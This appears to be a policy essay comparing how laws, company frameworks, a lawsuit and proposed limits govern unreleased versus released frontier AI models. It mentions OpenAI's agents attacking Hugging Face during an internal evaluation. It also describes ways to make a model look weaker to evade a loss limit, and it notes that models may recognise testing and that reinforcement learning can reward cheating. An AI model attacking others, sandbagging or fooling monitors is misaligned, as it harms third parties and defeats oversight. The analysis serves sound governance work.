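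The public part of the process begins at deployment, when a developer has to publish a transparency report on the new model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, which can happen before public release. If Mythos Preview met the computing threshold, giving it to partners in April 2026 was a deployment under California law, two months before the public got a comparable model.

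Every three months, regulators receive confidential summaries of risk assessments covering the internal use of models. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so the whole period could have fallen between two summaries. The laws require faster reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California also protects employees who report dangers, but New York's law has no equivalent provision.

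### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will. Companies can sign the Act's code of practice to show compliance, and those that do also agree to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development.

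It is less clear whether the Act covers internal use. Its rules for general-purpose models refer to "placing on the market", which sounds like a release. Kwon and Casper argue that most internally used models are nevertheless covered. The Act's definition of putting an AI system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use", and one of the Act's explanatory recitals treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system that is put into service. Since a model normally needs tools and other software to do useful work inside a company, internal use would usually meet this description. Courts have not yet tested the argument.

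Two research exemptions complicate how the EU AI Act applies to unreleased AI. Article 2(6) excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this covers, for example, a deliberately flawed model that scientists build to study safety, but not an AI that helps develop a company's next product. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. In their view, this exemption ends once the company starts using the system internally.

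OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. If the unreleased model was only being tested, the company could argue that the second exemption applied. If staff were already using the same model for ordinary work, the argument would be much weaker. The legal position would therefore depend on how else OpenAI used the model, even though those other uses did not change the attack's effect on Hugging Face.

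Regulators also receive more information about a model when it is released. Under the code, a company should give them a detailed report when it places a model on the market, including test results and a description of the model's capabilities. For models that stay internal, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety process and reports of serious incidents.

### Three gaps in the law

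Kwon and Casper examined these laws and a proposed US federal law as they stood in January 2026. They found three gaps in how the laws handle internal use.

California's and New York's laws refer to "extensive" internal use without defining it, so the term could mean many users, long use, or heavy reliance on the results. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let regulators demand code, training data and model weights, but its ban on deployment without compliance would apply only when a system left the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for years without triggering the ban.

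A second gap arises because internal models can change continuously. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further every day in February and connect it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, although no single change was large. A regulator can normally examine a product version by version, but staff may come to rely on an internal model without any clear moment of deployment. European rules require a new assessment after a material change, and the state laws let companies write their own criteria for updates. In both systems, the company decides whether a change is big enough.

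The third gap is that regulators lack information about internal models. Users, independent researchers and journalists may notice a problem with a public model even if its developer stays silent. Regulators have no comparable way to discover an internal model. They can demand detailed documents only if they know what to ask for, and they may need those documents to find out that the law applies. New York's register identifies the companies to watch but not the models they have. Neither state has a way to check whether the quarterly summaries are accurate.

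Kwon and Casper trace these problems to laws designed for products that companies finish developing before anyone uses them. They contrast this approach with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial plans to regulators before testing a drug on people. They identify where oversight could fail by closely reading legal texts, but they don't measure how often it fails.

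Maheshwari and colleagues are more optimistic about what the existing rules can support. They propose one standard for risk reports on internal use that would satisfy the California, New York and European rules. A developer would write a report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and could generally concentrate on its most capable or most dangerous internal model. The reports would give regulators more useful information, but regulators would still need a way to verify it.

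### The White House Accord

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It calls for companies to track risks during both training and deployment and to commission outside safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Amodei writes that the accord also encourages steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's.

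The Accord does not limit how capable a model may become, and when signed, it had no mandatory timeline or penalty. In December, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These steps could improve oversight of unreleased models, but a company can follow the Accord and still train or release the world's most capable model.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

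On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company in San Francisco Superior Court, seeking a much stricter limit. They argue under California's Unfair Competition Law that the companies endanger public health, safety and property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) quotes the plaintiffs' objection, in their complaint, that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

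According to EconoTimes, the groups want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than "their most capable systems" on the date of the complaint. They separately ask the court to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research on more capable ones. The suit therefore covers training and internal AI-run research as well as release.

This limit is narrower than some descriptions of the case. Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, titled its announcement *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), which suggests a general halt, and Swenson refers to a ban on "new AI models". Under the wording in EconoTimes, a company could still develop a cheaper or safer model, as long as it was no more capable than the company's best existing one.

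The baseline is each developer's strongest system on a fixed date, which, if the reported wording is read literally, includes unreleased models. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released three days before the suit, scored 179.4. The company's September internal model scored 181.8, and its November one, which may not have existed by the 12th, scored 186.3. Counting unreleased models would therefore let Anthropic go 2.4 to 6.9 points higher, or one to three months further at its recent pace.

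A baseline of released models would be easier to enforce, because independent testers had already measured them. If the baseline included unreleased models, the court would have to establish what each company had on November 12, although it could order the companies to hand over records. A judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means when a model improves in some areas and gets worse in others.

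"Their" is ambiguous too. If it refers to each company separately, those that were behind in November would have to stay behind. If it refers to the five together, the weaker ones could catch up with the leader but not pass it. Either way, the limit would not rise when a company outside the lawsuit launched a stronger model, whereas a single launch by a rival could loosen the promise Moskovitz described.

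### Triggers and yardsticks compared

The table lists what each text requires at each stage and what it compares a model with. The lawsuit's entries are requests that the court has not granted.

| Text | Training | Internal use | Release | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise as Moskovitz and Gwern understood it | No limit | No limit | No launch that meaningfully advances the frontier | Best model released by a rival |
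| Anthropic's steps of November 2026 | Next pretraining run delayed at least six weeks | 14-day wait before capabilities research | General release of new advanced models paused | "The frontier", undefined, for the 14-day wait |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, version 3.4 | Delay if certain conditions about rivals apply | Risk reports on significantly riskier models | Risk reports; delay under the same conditions | Danger thresholds, models already analyzed in public, and what rivals have built or soon will |
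| OpenAI's framework, version 2, with the November 2026 reviews | Security at High, full safeguards at Critical | Review before staff use | Review, and safeguards at High | Danger thresholds, which OpenAI may adjust after a rival's release |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.0 | Conditions for halting development | Safety review of large-scale use for models highly capable at AI research | Safety review at critical levels | Danger thresholds; adoption may depend on rivals' precautions |
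| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework | Review before extensive use, quarterly summaries | Transparency report, due even for partner access | Computing power and the company's own risk thresholds |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration and published safety framework | Review before extensive use, quarterly summaries | Transparency report, due even for partner access | Computing power and the company's own risk thresholds |
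| EU AI Act and code of practice | Notification and risk assessment | Probably covered, with less detailed reporting | Detailed model report | Computing power and risk levels the company defines |
| White House Accord | Risk tracking | Outside checks, without a specific trigger for internal use | Risk tracking | None |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | No system above the baseline | No autonomous AI research on more capable systems | No system above the baseline | Defendants' most capable systems on November 12, 2026 |

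## Which definition a restraint condition should use

A restraint condition works best when it compares models with a fixed level of capability and has separate rules for training, internal use and release. If the benchmark were the most capable released model, companies could build and use anything in secret. If it were the most capable model that exists, companies couldn't apply it, because none of them knows enough about its rivals' models. It is harder to decide how far to rely on rules about internal models, since outsiders can barely see those models.

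### Four tests

A useful condition has to pass four tests:

1. It catches the acts that cause the harm.
2. Outsiders can check whether a developer has kept it.
3. A developer cannot satisfy it by relabelling an act or keeping it secret.
4. One developer's advance does not excuse the next developer's.

Westover and Sheffield set similar requirements for deciding which uses of computing power a slowdown should limit. The limit should substantially slow AI progress, still work when companies reframe their work to escape it, and be simple enough that reasonable experts agree on how it applies. Westover and Sheffield do not need the fourth test, because an amount of computing power does not depend on what rivals have.

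They also point out that simply counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all their requirements. They prefer a narrower definition so that companies can still do safety research and the public keeps its access. A ban on all training would likewise do well on the four tests above. The tests can identify a bad condition, but they don't show whether a good one's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

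A rule can easily fail the fourth test by accident. Measurements of capability are imprecise, so a rule against advancing the frontier needs some tolerance. Suppose five companies agree that a launch counts as an advance only if it beats the best public model by more than 2 points. If they take turns launching models exactly 2 points better than the last, 14 or 15 launches would raise the public frontier by about 29 points in a year, which is Anthropic's recent pace. That is about three launches per company per year, and Anthropic alone launched at least four leading models between June and November 2026. The companies could all follow the rule without slowing down. Measuring the 2 points from the best public model on a stated date would solve this, but the rule would then use a fixed level instead of the moving frontier.

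### Five candidates on the same cases

Two triggers and two yardsticks give four possible conditions, one of which forbids nothing. The other three are candidates here, along with two that do not depend on a frontier:

- Launch cap: no company may release a model more capable than the best public model.
- Record cap: no company may train a model more capable than the strongest one anyone has trained.
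- Public-level cap: no company may train a model more capable than the best public model.
- Stage rules: a company must assess the risks before training, wait before using a new model for AI research, and test its safeguards before giving outsiders access.
- Fixed limit: no company may train, use or share a model above a stated score until it has shown that certain safeguards work.

Suppose the best public model scores 180. Company A has two unreleased models that score 184 and 187, and nobody has a stronger one. Company B's best model scores 178. The fixed limit is 185. All the rules start today, so nobody has broken one by training a model earlier.

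| Case | Launch cap | Record cap | Public-level cap | Stage rules | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trains a 190 model and uses it only for AI research | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Assessment before training, then a wait | Forbidden without the safeguards |
| A releases its 184 model and keeps the 187 one | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the safeguards pass | Allowed |
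| B trains a 186 model to match a secret model it suspects A has | Allowed | Allowed, but only because B is right | Forbidden | Assessment before training | Forbidden without the safeguards |
| Company C publishes the weights of a 172 model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the model is safe without safeguards | Allowed |
| A gives 50 partners access to its 187 model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if partners are vetted and secure | Forbidden without the safeguards |

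The launch cap forbids only the release of the 184 model. That release would leave A no stronger than before, but it could help attackers and rivals, so there may be good reason to forbid it. However, the cap offers no protection against AI secretly speeding up AI research.

The launch cap also allows partner access, because the released frontier counts only what the general public can use. A company could expand access from 50 partners to 200, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and then to 2,000. The cap would close this loophole if it counted any outside access as a release, as California and New York do when they define deployment.

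Under the record cap, whether B breaks the rule depends on the score of A's best model, which B cannot see. If that model scored only 182, the same training run would break the rule. An independent evaluator with access to both companies could tell B whether a planned model was allowed, but the answers would reveal how strong A's secret model is. If B learned that it could train a 186 model but not a 188 one, it would know the best secret model's score to within two points. Knowing this can lead close competitors to cut corners.

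The public-level cap restricts training the most of the three, but it protects the leader. A already has its 187 model and can use it for research, while B may not train anything above 180 until someone releases a better model. Every release by A would raise the limit for B, so A has a reason to keep its models secret, even though people might support the cap because they fear secret models.

Company C's open-weight model is below every ceiling in the example. Its danger comes from the form of release, since nobody can withdraw the model and users can remove its safeguards. A fixed limit could cover it if the limit were lower for open weights than for models behind a paid interface.

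A restraint condition should combine fixed limits on capability with stage rules, which specify the acts it covers. Under stage rules alone, a company could complete its assessment, wait and go ahead however capable its model is. A single limit without stages would treat a model in a locked data center the same as one that anyone can download. Even with both, it is difficult to decide where to set each limit and what a company must show before it may go further.

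### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki proposed a fixed limit on training in November 2026. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Developers would commit not to cross a limit based on pretraining loss and other measurements until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. The milestone could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behavior. Companies would then agree on the next limit.

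Pachocki wants limits because he expects safety checks to become less reliable in the same range of loss where he expects further transformative capabilities. He expects today's main auditing methods to work less well there and models to recognize more often that they are being tested or trained.

A limit on loss would constrain the most capable model that exists, released or not, because pretraining sets a model's loss. OpenAI could reach such a limit soon. Its unreleased model has a loss of 0.732, and Pachocki's range is 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI's loss falls by 0.156 a year, the 2026 pace that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimated, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At its slower average pace since GPT-4, it would take about ten months to reach 0.70 and sixteen to reach 0.68. At the faster pace, companies would have to agree on a limit of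 0.70 by early February 2027 to stop OpenAI from crossing it first.

Nobody is clearly responsible for checking the limit. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki does not name an adjudicator. Kaplan reads the proposal as something each company could adopt on its own. OpenAI employees replied to early criticism by saying that the idea was not yet a specific proposal.

Some of that criticism concerned units. Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to any common limit. The correction is simple if both companies test on the same text:

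loss per character = loss per token × number of tokens / number of characters

Suppose one company's model splits a 1,000-character text into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.72 per token. Another company's model splits it into 400 tokens and has a loss of 0.45 per token. Both models have a loss of 0.18 per character, so they predict the text equally well. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test text for all the frontier companies.

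Cheating is a harder problem. Companies normally want high test scores, but under a limit, a company whose model appears less capable gets to keep training. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z.

A less extreme version would be enough to evade a limit. If one token in 1,000 contains a Z and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of e^−50, its average loss rises by about 0.05. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would then appear to have a loss of 0.73, about the same as OpenAI's current internal model.

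Larsen and colleagues expect that auditors would notice a trick this crude. Auditors could read the training code and data, then train the model a little more to bring out any abilities the company had hidden. They would find it harder to judge a company that changed how it divides text into tokens or trained its model to predict several tokens at once, because the company might have good technical reasons for doing so. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is still harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives.

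A week later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman broadened the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Because these limits are measured against human ability, they don't depend on the most capable model that exists or the most capable model released. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

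In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that a movable limit may restrain nobody. But a limit has done its job if developers raise it because they have built better safeguards, whereas raising it because a competitor has already crossed it uses one company's advance to justify another's.

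### What a limit on loss would miss

Kaplan answered Pachocki on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists the objections: loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, companies can shift the number, and a limit may push companies toward more dangerous training.

OpenAI's older models illustrate the first objection. A minimum loss of 0.88 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even smarter systems despite the limit.

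On the second objection, oaoage reports that a company can change its loss by how it sets up training or formats the test. Even two honest companies could make different choices and end up with different amounts of room under the same limit.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI less safe. A company barred from pretraining a better model could put its chips and researchers into reinforcement learning instead. Reinforcement learning rewards results, which a model can sometimes get by cheating. Companies already invest heavily in reinforcement learning, so it is uncertain how much a limit would shift their efforts. But if the shift were large, models could become harder to trust while staying under the limit.

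Adding a limit on the finished model's capability would address both the missed gains and the incentive to move work into reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, Kaplan wants to combine measures of overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies can apply all three measures to unreleased models, so the measures suit a condition based on the most capable model that exists. Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others, which would let developers compare results but would not let outsiders check them.

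This answered a complaint from Mowshowitz, who wrote on November 30 that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative to loss. The new measures track the danger more directly but are less precise. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Using Anthropic's index, METR estimated the company's acceleration at 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. The same data could therefore put Anthropic well below or well above a limit of 2 times.

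A company knows a model's loss when pretraining ends, before it has invested in making the model useful, but it can measure overall capability only after post-training. A low loss could therefore trigger a review before reinforcement learning begins, and capability tests could later determine whether staff may use the finished model.

### Progress that piles up behind a limit

A limit on models does not stop researchers from finding better ways to train them, so unused methods build up. Larsen and colleagues consider this buildup, a form of overhang, a significant drawback of Pachocki's proposal.

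Suppose the strongest model scores 160, scores normally rise by 20 points a year, and serious danger begins at 175. Without a limit, companies would reach 175 in nine months. Now suppose they agree not to train any model above 160 for a year.

If research stops too, companies reach 175 after 21 months, so the limit delays them by a full year. If research continues and they can use all of it as soon as the limit ends, their next model could score 180. They would then reach 175 soon after month 12, and the limit would have delayed them by only about three months plus training time. The actual delay is probably in between, because researchers cannot perfect every method without large training runs.

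Stored progress can also be stolen or leaked. If a thief or a departing employee takes a year's worth of new methods to a company outside the agreement, that company can use them immediately. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of Pachocki's proposal who commented on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a theft by China would probably end the slowdown.

Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss, even in its simple form, and would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. They think that egregious cheating can be detected and that the limit's incompleteness is a reason to add further limits later.

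Stein-Perlman is more skeptical. He argues that restricting the models companies may create is a fundamentally bad way to slow AI down, and that the important thing is to limit AI research itself. He also points out that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. This is a problem for any fixed limit that ends when safeguards are good enough, because without an agreed way to tell when they are, companies will argue about it under commercial pressure, or the limit will become permanent by default.

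He would rather cap the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, as Larsen and Dean propose. Such a cap doesn't depend on a measure of capability, so nobody has to decide whether the frontier is the most capable model that exists or the most capable model released. It slows the existing frontier by limiting the computing power used to advance it.

Larsen and Dean describe how a company could prove that it was obeying:

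1. It logs every computing job, recording who ran it, how many chip-hours it took, and which model or data it involved.
2. It uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor verifies the figures.

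They think this basic scheme would not withstand determined cheating. A company could, for example, rent chips elsewhere or describe capabilities research as something else. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. To make relabelling harder, they count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield also prefer to count too much rather than too little.

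A compute cap also creates an overhang, since a company could move its chips back to capabilities work the day the cap ended. But the company would have done less research in the meantime, so it would have fewer new methods ready to use.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's September 2026 essay sets out three steps: independent evaluators working inside each frontier company, coordination among companies and governments in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He writes that pacing does not mean halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

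His November essay proposes a federal law based on five principles, which Parekh (2026) summarizes in the newsletter article *AI*. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training. Evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. They also could not train or deploy models past set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

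This proposal combines stage rules and fixed limits. Most of it applies to the most capable models that exist, but testers could also stop a release. Of the current proposals, it comes closest to covering all five cases in the table, although most of the thresholds and definitions would still have to be written.

Parekh reports that the waiting period in the law would be 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. At its recent pace of 29 points a year, Anthropic gains 4.8 points in 60 days and 7.2 in 90. Its best internal model was 6.9 points ahead of its best public one in December, so a wait of 87 days would leave its capabilities researchers with models about as good as the public's.

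The word "significantly" could become a loophole. Suppose an improvement of 5 points counts as significant. A company could train four models, each 2 points better than the one before, and gain 8 points without having to wait. The law should therefore compare each new model with the last one that went through a full waiting period, not with its immediate predecessor.

Anthropic's voluntary wait has a second possible loophole, because staff may use a new model for safety and security work from the first day. The exemption makes sense, since a slowdown is supposed to give people time for this work. But some research, such as work on making a model follow instructions, can make the model both safer and more capable. If the company decides how to classify this mixed work, it can avoid much of the wait by calling it safety work. Larsen and Dean's rule that mixed work counts as capabilities work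 would prevent this, but it would also delay some useful safety research.

The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so its scope depends on how the frontier is defined. If the law counts only released models, a company that releases nothing could train the world's strongest model and remain exempt. If it counts all existing models, regulators would have to find out what every serious developer has before they know whom to regulate. A threshold based on spending or computing power would be easier to apply. The definition of "near" would also matter, because a company that publishes an open-weight model several months behind the leaders might be exempt.

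Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. In a related criticism, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of trying to set an example as a leading developer also encourages others to race toward superintelligence.

Under any voluntary speed limit, a company that believes it can do good only while it leads has a reason to shorten its own wait whenever a rival advances. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that the day before Amodei announced Anthropic's new steps, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. A legal requirement would bind both companies, so neither would lose ground to the other by waiting.

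### What embedded evaluators could check

Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. The evaluators would help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compares them with bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

To enforce a limit on existing models, evaluators would first need a complete list of training runs. They could check the list against the company's computing records, since a large secret run would leave many chip-hours unexplained. They would then run the agreed tests on every version that staff use, and inspect the training code and data for signs that the company had made a model look weaker than it was.

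This work is much easier with a fixed limit than with one based on rivals' models. Evaluators at one company can compare its models with a published number without knowing anything about other companies. They can announce that the company is within the limit and when they last checked, which reveals little to competitors. Under the record cap, evaluators from all the companies would have to pool information about their strongest secret models. Amodei expects some forms of coordination between companies to be legally difficult without government support.

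METR's work at Anthropic shows why the tests need to be agreed in advance. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. In such cases, readers have to trust the evaluators' judgment as well as their honesty.

A yes-or-no result on an agreed test leaves less to interpretation. The evaluators would also need the right to publish that result, and any refusal to give them access, without the company's approval. Bank supervisors have legal authority, but an evaluator working inside a company by invitation could lose access after an unwelcome finding. This is one reason to put the arrangement into legislation.

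Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, so it may soon be clear how much they can publish. But if other companies don't allow similar access, outsiders could verify an industry-wide limit on existing models only at Anthropic and would have to trust the other companies to comply.

### Existing models or released ones

A rule with a fixed capability level makes clear what to compare a model with, but not whether the rule applies to all existing models or only to released ones. A company or government without inside access may have to choose between the two.

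The argument for covering existing models is that such a rule addresses more of the harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while running mostly on an unreleased model, and companies get their research speed-up from models the public cannot use. A rule on training also covers later releases, because a company cannot release a model it never trained. A rule that applies only at release comes too late for the risks from internal use and gives companies a reason not to release their best models.

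The argument for covering only released models is that outsiders can check whether a company has kept the rule. Independent testers measured Kimi K3's hacking abilities within a week of its launch without needing Moonshot's permission. If nobody can verify compliance with a rule on secret models, the rule may be worse than no rule, because honest companies would slow down while dishonest ones overtook them, and the public would believe both were obeying.

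Public checking also has limits. Outsiders discover a violation only after the model is available, which is too late if the developer has published the weights. They may also be testing a restricted product, as they were with Fable 5. Anyone can confirm that a model was launched, but measuring its full capabilities may require the company's help.

The choice depends on s, the share of catastrophic risk that comes from released models, and p, the chance that evaluators catch a violation of a training rule. If outsiders notice every forbidden release, a release rule addresses a share s of the risk. A training rule addresses all of the risk, but only with probability p, so it prevents more harm when p is greater than s.

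Someone who thinks 40% of the risk comes from released models should prefer the training rule if evaluators would catch more than 40% of violations. If they think the share is 80%, evaluators would need to catch more than 80%. Nobody has measured the share of risk or the catch rate, and the comparison leaves out the burdens each rule imposes. It also slightly favors the release rule because it ignores research that companies would move out of public view. Even so, two people who agree on every fact about AI risk can choose different rules because they disagree about how many violations evaluators would catch.

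If a company makes a promise today without inside checks, p is close to zero unless an employee speaks out, so outsiders can enforce only the part about releases. Such a promise can reduce misuse and some of the pressure on rivals, but the company should describe it as a promise about releases.

Where evaluators do have access, the two rules can reinforce each other. A law could forbid a company to release a new model unless evaluators have confirmed that its internal models are within the limits. A company that hid a training run or redacted the result would then lose a public launch and the revenue from it, which most companies could not go without for long. The penalty would be much weaker for a company with enough money to keep its best model for itself, so regulators would also need the power to stop its training directly.
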